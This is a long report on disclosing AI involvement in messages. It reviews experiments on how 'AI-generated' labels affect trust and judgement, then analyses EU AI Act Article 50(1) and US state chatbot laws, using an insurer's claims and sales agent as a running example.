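The most striking result comes from one of the oldest studies, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not say it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient human workers. When it said so at the start of the call, purchase rates fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

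More recent studies find smaller and less consistent effects. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes advertising research in which telling viewers about the AI cut the share who clicked by 2.23 percentage points, a large drop given that most people don't click on ads. The drop was larger for handmade products. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read part of a short story and then offer money or work to read the rest. Participants rated the story lower if its label named AI as the author, but the label made little difference to how much they offered to finish it. On social media, Wittenberg and colleagues found that the plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on willingness to share, while *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites other studies in which engagement fell.

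The effects of disclosure may vary partly because people act on what they believe about a source, and labels only partly determine those beliefs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a press photograph or a matching AI image, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. The image and its label made little difference on average. But many participants thought even the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who thought they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter. The researchers could not assign beliefs at random, so some of this gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

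Luo's customers also heard the notice by phone and could hang up immediately, whereas a claimant who reads it at the foot of a claims letter still needs the money. It would therefore be unwise to expect the notice in the letter to cut accepted offers by 80%.

### Why disclosure costs trust

Researchers have several explanations for the penalty, which fit different cases. Schilke and Reimann's evidence points to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. Students who expect a teacher to read their work may feel let down by AI grading even if the grade is right. This cause could in principle disappear as norms change.

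Authenticity matters more for creative work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the effect. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross. The researchers tried to remove this drop by describing the software as highly capable and by giving it a name and a gender, but PsyPost reports that neither worked reliably.

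A third possible explanation is that disclosure signals low effort. In the advertising research, viewers took disclosure as a sign of a low-effort advertisement and therefore a poor product. Readers in the study of 990 evaluations also mentioned lost sincerity and reduced effort. These explanations suggest that the insurer would lose less by disclosing AI in a payment confirmation than in an apology for a delay, because customers don't value the effort behind a payment confirmation.

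### Unlabelled content can look more authentic

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled content. If some pictures in a feed are labelled "AI-generated", viewers may conclude that the rest are real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It resembles the implied truth effect, an older finding that fact-checking warnings on some headlines make the others more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the older effect persisted even when experimenters told participants how the labelling worked.

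*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, measured how labels on AI images affected perceived authenticity among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each user saw twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images were labelled. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of its image by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019.

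The second effect is a fifth as large, but it applies to more images. With five or more unlabelled images for every labelled one, the total gain in belief would exceed the total loss. Some of that gain is desirable, because people should believe real photographs. The estimated increase was 0.024 for authentic photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the increase for AI images was not statistically significant. The study was too small to determine which kind of image benefits. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

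This effect may be smaller in private messages. In the patient study, naming the clinician as author made no significant difference compared with naming no author, which suggests that patients already assumed a human had written the reply. If recipients already assume this, labelling some letters as AI-written can do little to make the others seem human-written. But as more people come to suspect AI, a company that labels some letters could lead recipients to think staff wrote the rest.

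In an earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that the surrounding content can also affect how much disclosure lowers trust. They presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written either by AI or by the hosts. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and host-written profiles. If the mixture creates suspicion, labelling everything would reduce trust less than labelling only some things, although the experiment tested only accommodation profiles.

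### Whether people get used to it

Habituation could weaken the effects of disclosure in two ways. People might come to accept AI, so that they still notice the label but no longer mind. Or they might stop noticing labels, as they do with cookie banners. The trust penalty would shrink in both cases, but in the second the label would also stop informing people.

Most of the evidence is indirect. Professionals who often use AI view AI-assisted writing more favourably, and readers who know more about AI penalise it less. But these comparisons are between different people, and enthusiasts may have been more forgiving before they ever used AI. The British study offers a better test because it randomly gave half its participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The explanation reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.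 This shows that context can soften a first reaction to a label, but not how people would react after seeing many labels.

Studies from different years don't show that the effect of an "AI-generated" label has weakened. The label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations among Americans in late 2023 and by 0.27 among Germans in April 2025, but the studies also differed in country, images and questions. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed the same people over repeated sessions with a chatbot, and they came to see it as more competent and useful and felt closer to it. People chose to talk to this assistant, so the finding may not apply to a letter from an insurer.

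A direct test would have to separate a first reaction from a practised one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for decision tools, and it works equally well for labels:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here τₜ is the total effect at the t-th encounter, δₜ is the immediate effect and Δₜ is the part due to habituation. Suppose a label on the tenth letter lowers trust by 0.3 points among people who have never seen one, but by only 0.1 among people whose previous nine letters were also labelled. Then δ₁₀ is −0.3, Δ₁₀ is +0.2 and τ₁₀ is −0.1. Most experiments on disclosure show each person one labelled message, so they can estimate only the first reaction.

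### "Generated by AI", "AI-assisted" and "reviewed by a person"

Labels that hint at deception usually have a stronger effect than labels about origin. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". In their second, a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. But Pawelczyk and colleagues found almost no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading", perhaps because both versions came with a sentence mentioning AI.

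For office writing, it is more useful to compare AI that drafts with AI that edits. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that disclosing AI editing barely changed readers' ratings of argumentative essays and slightly lowered their ratings of creative stories, while disclosing AI drafting lowered ratings sharply. Milder wording does not always help. Raj and colleagues found a penalty even when AI had only assisted, and Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust under each framing they tried.

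More detail is not necessarily better either. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) gave news readers no disclosure, a single line or a detailed account of how AI had helped. Trust averaged 10.3, 10.4 and 9.9 respectively. Almost all of the drop came from lifestyle articles, where trust fell from 9.9 with no disclosure to 9.2 with the detailed one. Trust in political articles was about the same for all three versions. When the topic is light, a long disclosure may make readers suspect that something needs explaining.

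There is little evidence on how people respond to disclosures that say a person reviewed the text. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their patients to rank five disclosures, and the most popular, with a third of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Patients evidently prefer a disclosure that names a clinician first. The ranking doesn't show whether this wording would reduce the disclosure penalty, and it would overstate the physician's part if the physician had barely changed the draft. The value of saying that a person reviewed the text also depends on how many errors reviewers catch, which is a separate question.

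### Early and late notice

In the sales-call experiment, disclosing the chatbot after the conversation reduced the damage to sales. By then, customers had heard the offer and formed an opinion of the caller. Late disclosure can help the seller, but it does little to help customers make an informed choice if they have already made up their minds.

Late disclosure of AI authorship still lowers people's ratings of creative work and written answers. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites evidence that people lower their evaluations when they learn of AI authorship after forming a first impression. *LLM or Human?* describes participants who preferred AI-written answers until they learned the source. The effect may differ from that in sales because a sale is harder to reverse than a rating.

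People may also take late disclosure as a sign that the sender was hiding AI involvement. A claimant might react this way on learning from an insurer's second letter that an agent drafted the first. Experiments have not established how long a sender can wait before disclosure has this effect.

### Less trust or better judgement

A fall in trust after disclosure can be a good result if people had trusted too much. Trust is well calibrated when people believe accurate messages and doubt inaccurate ones. To test whether a label improves calibration, researchers need to show people both kinds of message and compare how the label changes their judgements of each.

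Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, did this with a method called signal detection. Let H be the share of true claims that a person accepts, and F the share of false claims that the same person accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Two quantities follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

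The statistic d′ measures how well someone tells true from false, and c measures a general reluctance to believe. Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones, so that d′ is about 0.52. If a label lowers those rates to 50% and 30%, only c rises, meaning the reader is more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. If the label instead leaves acceptance of true claims at 70% and cuts acceptance of false ones to 30%, d′ doubles to about 1.05, which is presumably what lawmakers hope for.

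In the experiment, 1,354 participants from the US and the EU judged whether claims in social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and each half included true and false claims. Participants correctly judged false claims next to AI images 84.9% of the time with labels and 82.1% without. But participants who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims next to AI images and to accept false claims next to human-made ones. Overall, d′, which measures how well participants told true claims from false ones, was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, while c, which measures their bias towards answering "true" or "false", did not differ significantly. The figure for labels includes a group in which the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts.

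So people treated the label as a sign of falsehood. They trusted labelled posts less and unlabelled posts more, without getting better at judging either. How much harm this does depends on how often AI images accompany false claims. In the experiment, they accompanied true and false claims equally often. In a feed where most AI images are misleading, the same habit would improve people's judgements.

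In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a study of 433 people in China who read science posts, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that an AI label made correct posts 0.21 points less credible on a five-point scale and false posts about 0.71 points more credible. They suggest that readers associated AI with objectivity. The study used only eight posts and its result contradicts most other work, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The larger study of partial labelling also found that labels reduced belief in true posts.

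Researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of change with other study designs. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. The British study gave each reader only one article, so it could show only that belief fell. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person. A client who trusts a designer less after learning about AI may be prejudiced or have learned something true about how the designer works.

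The patient study gives a partial answer because it varied the true author and the stated author separately. Telling patients that AI wrote a reply lowered their satisfaction by about the same amount whether AI or a physician had written it. Patients liked the AI's replies better when they judged the text itself, so the penalty did not reflect the quality of the text. However, patients can be satisfied with a reply that is medically wrong.

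### How far this applies to agentic workflows

Nearly all of these experiments tested a single text with a single stated author. Cavalier and colleagues came closest to testing a workflow, because physicians reviewed the AI's drafts and made minimal changes. But patients read imagined exchanges, and the main experiment attributed each reply either to AI or to the clinician, never to both. The sales calls involved real customers and real money, but one machine did all the talking. None of the experiments tested a message that an agent drafted, a person edited and an automated system sent to someone with a personal stake in the reply.

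An experiment that labels messages "AI-generated" cannot show which step recipients care about, because the label doesn't show which steps the AI did or whether a person checked them. A claimant might not mind that an agent phrased the letter but object that it calculated the payout, or might object to neither if a handler had checked the sum.

An insurer could test this fairly cheaply because it already sends thousands of letters. It could randomly vary whether they mention the agent's draft, the handler's check, both or neither. Counting complaints would measure lost trust. To measure calibration, the insurer would also have to audit a sample of the offers and see whether claimants who received the fuller notice challenged more of the wrong offers without challenging more of the right ones.

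## Direct interaction: the European rule for agents that talk to people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Natural persons are human beings rather than companies. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The rule exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, but not a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public. An insurer in the EU has less freedom to test different notices on messages that its agent sends alone than on letters that its handlers check and send, because many of the agent's messages need an interaction notice.

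Article 50 does not explain what "interact" or "directly" means. The Commission explained both terms in its guidelines of 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty began, as the law firm William Fry noted in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably start from them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Article means.

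### The four elements

The European Commission divides the rule into four elements, and a system must meet all of them.

| Element | Inside the rule | Outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | A language model that answers customers' emails | A traditional out-of-office reply |
| Intended to interact | A chatbot that handles complaints | A camera that opens a door when it recognises a face |
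| Directly | A voice agent that answers the claims line | A tool that suggests wording to a handler during a call |
| With natural persons | An agent that emails a plumber | A robot in a closed factory |

The first element depends on how the software produces its reply. If the insurer's mail server answers every email with "We have received your claim", it is following a fixed rule, and the insurer doesn't need to give notice. The insurer is using AI if a language model reads the email and writes an acknowledgement that mentions the burst pipe. The claimant may not be able to tell which kind of software wrote the reply, and a rule-based bot with a human name can mislead people as much as a language model can.

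Interaction means a two-way exchange with what the European Commission calls a "genuine conversational or responsive character". The person must be able to give the system input, and the system must be able to respond to it in context. A single question and answer is enough, but the guidelines exclude single-turn route planners, presumably because people don't experience planning a route as a conversation. It is therefore debatable whether the rule covers a box on the insurer's website that takes a question about a policy and returns one paragraph.

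An agent can be interacting with a person regardless of who starts the exchange. An agent that emails the claimant to ask for photographs of the damage is interacting, because its message invites a human response.

Direct interaction usually happens in real time or nearly so, but the guidelines include systems that write and send messages, so an exchange of emails over several days can qualify. The interaction is indirect when a person stands between the AI and the recipient, so replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent fall outside the rule. Replies are not exempt merely because someone could have stepped in.

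The last element covers people at work as well as consumers. A receptionist who answers the agent's email for a plumbing firm is still a natural person. The rule does not cover background calls between machines if nobody is meant to see the result.

### Agents whose contacts nobody can foresee

The provider of an agent, unlike the provider of a chatbot, may not know that its product will talk to people. Suppose a firm sells an agent that orders spare parts. Most suppliers take orders through software, but one takes them by email, and a warehouse manager there replies with a question about sizes. The agent is now corresponding with a person, which the firm may never have planned for.

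A draft of the guidelines published in May (European Commission, 2026) covered agents "designed to interact" with people, but the final version covers agents that are capable of doing so. If a provider cannot reliably tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The spare-parts agent would have to identify itself in every emailed order, since a person might open it, but not when it places an order through a supplier's software.

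The European Commission wants disclosure implemented "at the architecture level" as well as by instruction. That makes sense because a language model may fail to follow an instruction, especially in a long task. If the agent's email tool adds a label to every outgoing message, the label appears whatever the model writes.

Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout of the law firm Stibbe, writing in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, argue that the "capable" test goes beyond the Act's wording, because "intended" refers to the purpose of the design. They have a point, but it affects fewer agents than it might seem. A firm that sells an agent for managing correspondence can hardly deny that it intended the agent to write to people. A court could decide either way on products like the spare-parts agent, but most providers have little reason to dispute the test, because labelling an order that only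 software reads costs them almost nothing.

### A call to a restaurant and a text that nobody can answer

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a table for four, and the agent phones the restaurant. The agent is an AI system because a model composes its sentences. The interaction is direct, even though the agent started the call, because the host can ask about allergies and get an answer in real time with nobody in between. The host is a natural person even while working for the restaurant. The exception for obvious cases would not apply, because the host did not choose to use AI and may hear a convincing human voice. The agent therefore has to say at the start that it is an AI system, and on the European Commission's reading it must also say whom it is calling for.

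If the agent had used the restaurant's online booking form, the host would have seen only a name and a time in the diary. That probably would not have required an interaction notice, because the host would not have interacted with the agent.

A one-way notification is harder to classify. Suppose the insurer's agent writes a text saying that a plumber will come on Tuesday morning and sends it from a number that accepts no replies. The claimant can't give the agent any input, so there is no two-way exchange and the text probably falls outside Article 50(1). Adding "Reply YES to confirm" would bring it within the rule if the agent handles the replies.

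The rule arguably covers even the text that accepts no replies. For agents, the European Commission looks at what the system can do, and the agent that sent this text may also answer emails. The guidelines also give an AI label at the top of an agent's email as an example of good notice, without mentioning whether the recipient can reply. A cautious provider would label messages whether or not they accept replies.

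For the claimant, the distinction is odd, because blocking replies to a message doesn't make it any clearer who wrote it. Little is at stake when the text is about a plumber's visit. But if the same number sent a text refusing the whole claim, there would still be no two-way exchange, and the claimant would have much more reason to want to know who or what had written it. Article 50(1) probably would not apply, though other duties might, such as the one on certain high-risk decisions.

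### Why the duty falls on the provider

The Act places the duty on the provider, who controls the design. A notice built into the product reaches everyone who deals with it, whichever company uses it. The provider's duty also covers the restaurant call, where the customer who sent the agent was using it privately and is therefore not a deployer under the Act. If the duty fell on deployers, nobody would owe the host a notice.

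The rule is weak when a business sets up an agent that it bought. The insurer may call the agent "Anna", write its instructions and put its messages into the company's email template. The template could cut off the provider's label, or the insurer could instruct the agent never to mention AI. Either would undo the notice, yet the insurer, as a deployer, has no duty under Article 50(1). The Stibbe lawyers on Lexgo observe only that deployers may need to cooperate in practice to make the notice work.

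The provider remains responsible, and the European Commission expects it to ensure that people are informed they are dealing with AI throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A provider would be wise to make the label difficult to switch off and to forbid customers from removing it. It would still struggle to notice if a customer altered an email template to remove the label.

An insurer is the provider of an agent if it builds the agent itself, or retrains a bought one and runs it under its own name, but not if it uses a bought agent as supplied. Choosing a name for a bought agent and writing its instructions fall somewhere between these cases, and businesses asked for a clearer line before the guidelines became final. AFME, an association of banks in Europe's financial markets, worried in its *Consultation Response* (2026) that a company could become a provider merely by using someone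 else's general-purpose system. ACT, an association of small software developers, asked in its *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026) for confirmation that fine-tuning, configuring or instructing another company's model would not make a small firm a provider. ACT was writing about machine-readable marks, but the same question arises for interaction notices.

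Both associations have an interest in a narrow definition, but ACT's concern is reasonable for marks, which a small firm cannot easily add to a model it doesn't control. The concern is weaker for interaction notices, because a firm that can write an agent's instructions can instruct it to tell people that it is an AI system.

Consumer law may close part of the gap. Article 50 leaves deployers' other transparency duties in place, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading statements and omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service. An insurer that told its agent to deny being AI would risk breaching that directive. Staying silent would less clearly be a breach, because someone would have to show that a human claims handler was a main characteristic of the insurance.

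### What counts as adequate notice

Providers can choose how to give notice, but it must be clear and distinguishable, and people must receive it no later than their first interaction. Clear means people notice and understand it, and distinguishable means it stands apart from the surrounding text. On the phone, the agent can say "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start, but a special tone alone is not enough. In an email, a label at the top works. Small print under the signature would probably fail because readers can easily miss it.

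The European Commission also suggests digital credentials that let recipients verify an agent's identity, for instance through the EU's digital identity wallets. These could help against a fraudster who discloses that an agent is AI but falsely claims it belongs to the insurer.

Several common practices are insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions, or a link to one
- a watermark or metadata that people cannot see
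- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like character that may mislead people

Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, applies the last point strictly. Its *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026) gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of an inadequate notice. An insurer's agent that signs its emails "Anna, digital claims assistant" would therefore need a plainer label.

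AFME wanted the Commission to delete the point about technical descriptions. The draft seemed to require providers to explain what a system does and what that means for the user, but Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission kept the point. The objection probably makes little difference, because the guidelines also accept "You are interacting with an AI system", a notice that doesn't explain what the system does.

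### When one notice is not enough

AFME also asked whether an agent that serves a bank's customers by email, chat and phone has to identify itself once or every time. The European Commission now says that one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases, but each new person and each new session requires another notice. The Commission's guidelines don't define what counts as a session in an email exchange that lasts three weeks, so labelling every email is the safest choice.

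Some situations are likely to require reminders as well, including long conversations with people in emotional distress, AI companions to which users may become attached, and systems that deal with children or elderly people. The guidelines also list insurance and complaints handling among the areas where people are more easily misled, so a claims agent would probably have to repeat its notice during a long phone call. The Commission lets the provider choose the interval but warns that people may stop noticing reminders that appear too often. Researchers have barely tested this habituation problem.

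The European Commission's final guidelines also treat disclosure as compulsory when someone asks whether they are dealing with AI or seems likely to be confused about it. The May draft only encouraged providers to have their systems disclose AI in these situations. If the claimant writes, "Thanks, Anna, I hope you get home before the storm", the agent should explain that it is an AI system, even if its first email carried a label.

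### The exception for obvious cases

A provider does not have to disclose the AI if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard comes from consumer law, where courts ask what an average consumer would understand. The provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then whether an average member of that audience would recognise that it is AI. The European Commission wants the exception limited to cases where there is almost no doubt, and expects the provider to show that its case qualifies.

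A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The insurer's handlers might count as such staff if they open the agent in its own window, but probably not if its drafts arrive in the same queue as those of junior colleagues. AKOS adds a robot with visible mechanical parts and a system at a specialist technical conference where the audience understands what it is.

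Systems open to the general public rarely qualify for the exception. The guidelines rule it out when vulnerable people who are less likely to recognise a system as AI may use it. This is in tension with another of the Commission's examples of an obvious case, an assistant built into a home appliance, because children and elderly people also use such appliances. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) says it is unclear how the test will work outside the Commission's examples.

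ACT argued that European consumers already understand that customer service uses conversational AI, and that a "help bot" button with an initial AI disclosure should be more than enough. The Commission was not persuaded that familiarity makes AI obvious, and its guidelines distinguish between knowing that AI agents exist and recognising one. They require notice for helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may mistake for human ones. This seems right, since a claimant may know that many insurers use agents and still not know whether Anna is one. But the two positions are close, because ACT's own example includes a disclosure at the start.

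AFME raised the problem of a voice assistant that may sound robotic when it goes on sale and much more human after a few updates. Such cases will probably become more common. Because the provider's duty lasts for the system's whole life, the provider would presumably have to add a notice once the voice became convincing. AFME also asked whether deployers could use the exception, but they have little need for it because the duty doesn't apply to them.

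Lemke and Böswald also thought the exception too generous, but for a different reason. In *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines*, they argue that people can still be manipulated when they are expert users or when it is obvious that they are dealing with a machine. They cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not change how persuasive it was. That evidence supports their broader claim that notice is necessary but not sufficient. It does not show that the exception should be narrower, because telling people something they already know would not protect them from persuasion either.

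### Penalties and enforcement

Article 50(1) applies even to systems already on the market when the duty began. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act this summer, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and gave existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. It gave no extra time for interaction notices. Ropes & Gray warns businesses against treating the Omnibus as a general extension.

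A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. A large provider with a turnover of 2 billion euros could pay up to 60 million, and a small one with a turnover of 4 million could pay up to 120,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether the provider cooperated. National authorities can also order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A firm that sells only one agent could lose more from a withdrawal than from the fine.

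National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the insurer's agent comes from a software firm that uses another company's model, a national authority would normally be responsible. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists certain financial institutions among the exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive powers.

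Ropes & Gray expect that interpretations may differ between countries because there are so many authorities. Providers can reduce that uncertainty for machine-readable marks by signing a code of practice that the European Commission has approved, but no such code covers interaction notices. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* state that providers choose adequate measures for these notices themselves, taking the guidelines into account.

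Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. But a claimant who believes that Anna is human has no reason to complain, so the most successful deceptions are the least likely to be reported. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, if they have the staff. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on member states designating authorities and giving them enough resources. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

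The first steps under the new powers have concerned AI models more than the agents built on them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There appears to be no published decision yet against a provider whose agent failed to identify itself. Agents may get more attention soon, since members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed them in November as a possible subject for its future advice.

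## Notice only if people are misled or ask: the rules in US states

EU law requires that people be told they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. US states mostly let a business use an AI agent without disclosing it, unless the silence could mislead someone or a customer asks. No state appears to have a law in force that requires businesses to disclose AI in every dealing with the public. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect.

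| Law | What triggers notice | Who must give it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Intent to mislead, to influence a sale or a vote | Anyone using a bot online | July 2019 |
| Maine's chatbot law | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Anyone trading with consumers | September 2025 |
| California's AB 1609 | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
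| Utah, ordinary sales | The consumer clearly asks | Businesses dealing with consumers | May 2025, in its current form |
| Utah, regulated services | The interaction is high-risk | People in regulated occupations | May 2025, in its current form |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | AI materially influences an important decision | Businesses using the system | January 2027 |

Suppose a large insurer's AI agent emails a homeowner to offer extra cover for burst pipes at an accurate price. It signs the email "Emma Clarke, Home Insurance Team", the name of an employee who does not exist. Nobody at the insurer reads the email before it goes out, and the agent answers any reply. The email would need a clear AI label in the EU, but in the US, whether the insurer must disclose the AI depends on where the homeowner lives.

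### Intent to mislead

California's bot law was the first of its kind in the country, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). Its central provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". To violate it, a business must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A business that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

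The invented name "Emma" is good evidence that the insurer wanted the homeowner to think a person was writing. But the price and coverage were real, so it would be hard to show that the insurer intended to deceive anyone about the content of the email. A prosecutor could argue that the writer's identity is part of the content, but the statute lists identity and content separately, and under the prosecutor's reading the content requirement would add nothing to the identity requirement.

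The email may fall outside the law anyway. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which does not clearly include a private email. It also limits "bot" to an automated account where all or almost all of the actions are not the result of a person. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, suggested that a customer-service account might not qualify as a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. The insurer might avoid the law by handing interested customers to its sales staff.

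### What a reasonable person would think

Maine's law has no intent requirement. Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies to anyone who uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to trade with consumers in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking they are engaging with a human. The business must notify the consumer clearly and conspicuously. Emma's email almost certainly needs a notice, because it gives a person's name and a team, and nothing in it suggests AI. A simple rule-based autoreply signed "Emma" might need one too, although EU law would not treat it as AI.

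The statute does not specify when or how often the notice must appear, as the law firm Wiley points out in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. A notice in the agent's fifth email might therefore technically comply, even though the first four emails would already have misled the homeowner.

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with gross annual revenue above $500 million nationally may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". The June version described in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) required disclosure only if the person "would be misled", so the final wording is a little stricter.

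This difference in wording could decide borderline cases. If the agent signed its emails only "Home Insurance Team", some readers would think a person wrote them and others would think a mailing system sent them. The insurer would probably still have to give notice under Maine's "may mislead", but it could reasonably argue that it didn't need to under "likely to be misled".

By using the name Emma Clarke, the insurer arguably breaks AB 1609's first rule, whether or not the name misleads anyone. Its best defence would be that a customer service chatbot, as defined, must give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", and an unsolicited first email doesn't respond to any input. But the agent that sent the email also answers replies, and the definition covers the system rather than each message, so the insurer would be unwise to rely on this defence. The law is less clear about people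 who are not yet customers, because the definition of a chatbot includes service to prospective customers, while the definition of a customer depends on having an account address in California.

AB 1609 also requires a covered business to offer customers a simple way to ask for a person during regular business hours. The business must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give a specific appointment within one business day. Once connected, the customer should not wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute limit for connecting does not apply to email requests, so the homeowner would do better to phone.

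The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis that "everybody hates" customer service chatbots. It cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. A union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill, and bankers and technology companies opposed it. The survey is better evidence for the right to reach a person than for the notice that a customer is dealing with AI, though customers who think a chatbot is human have no reason to use that right.

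Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. These amounts are trivial for a business of this size unless each message counts as a separate violation, and the law does not specify how to count them. If a court counted 1,000 unlabelled emails separately, the maximum penalty would be just under $10 million. The law exempts consumer reporting agencies and hospitals' healthcare communications, although another California law, AB 3030, covers some AI-written messages to patients.

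### When the consumer asks

In Utah, the insurer can send Emma's email without a notice. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to disclose the AI in a consumer transaction only "if the individual asks or otherwise prompts the supplier". The act uses an older law's definition of a consumer transaction, which excludes insurance, so this rule would not apply to the insurer even if the homeowner asked.

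The rule would apply if a plumbing company's agent emailed a homeowner under the name Emma to sell a pipe inspection. The homeowner's question must be "a clear and unambiguous request" to trigger disclosure. The agent could carry on as Emma if the homeowner replied, "Thanks, Emma, can you call me tomorrow?", but would have to disclose that it is AI if the reply were "Are you a real person?"

In Utah, people in licensed occupations regulated by the state's Department of Commerce must prominently disclose their use of AI without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving advice that someone might rely on for a significant personal decision. If an accountant's agent emails a client to ask for income figures, the accountant must disclose the AI in writing before the exchange starts. The rule probably doesn't cover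 the insurer's email either, because a separate department licenses insurance agents.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, Utah's original 2024 act required notice whenever a regulated professional used generative AI to interact with people, but legislators narrowed this requirement in 2025. They also extended the act to July 2027.

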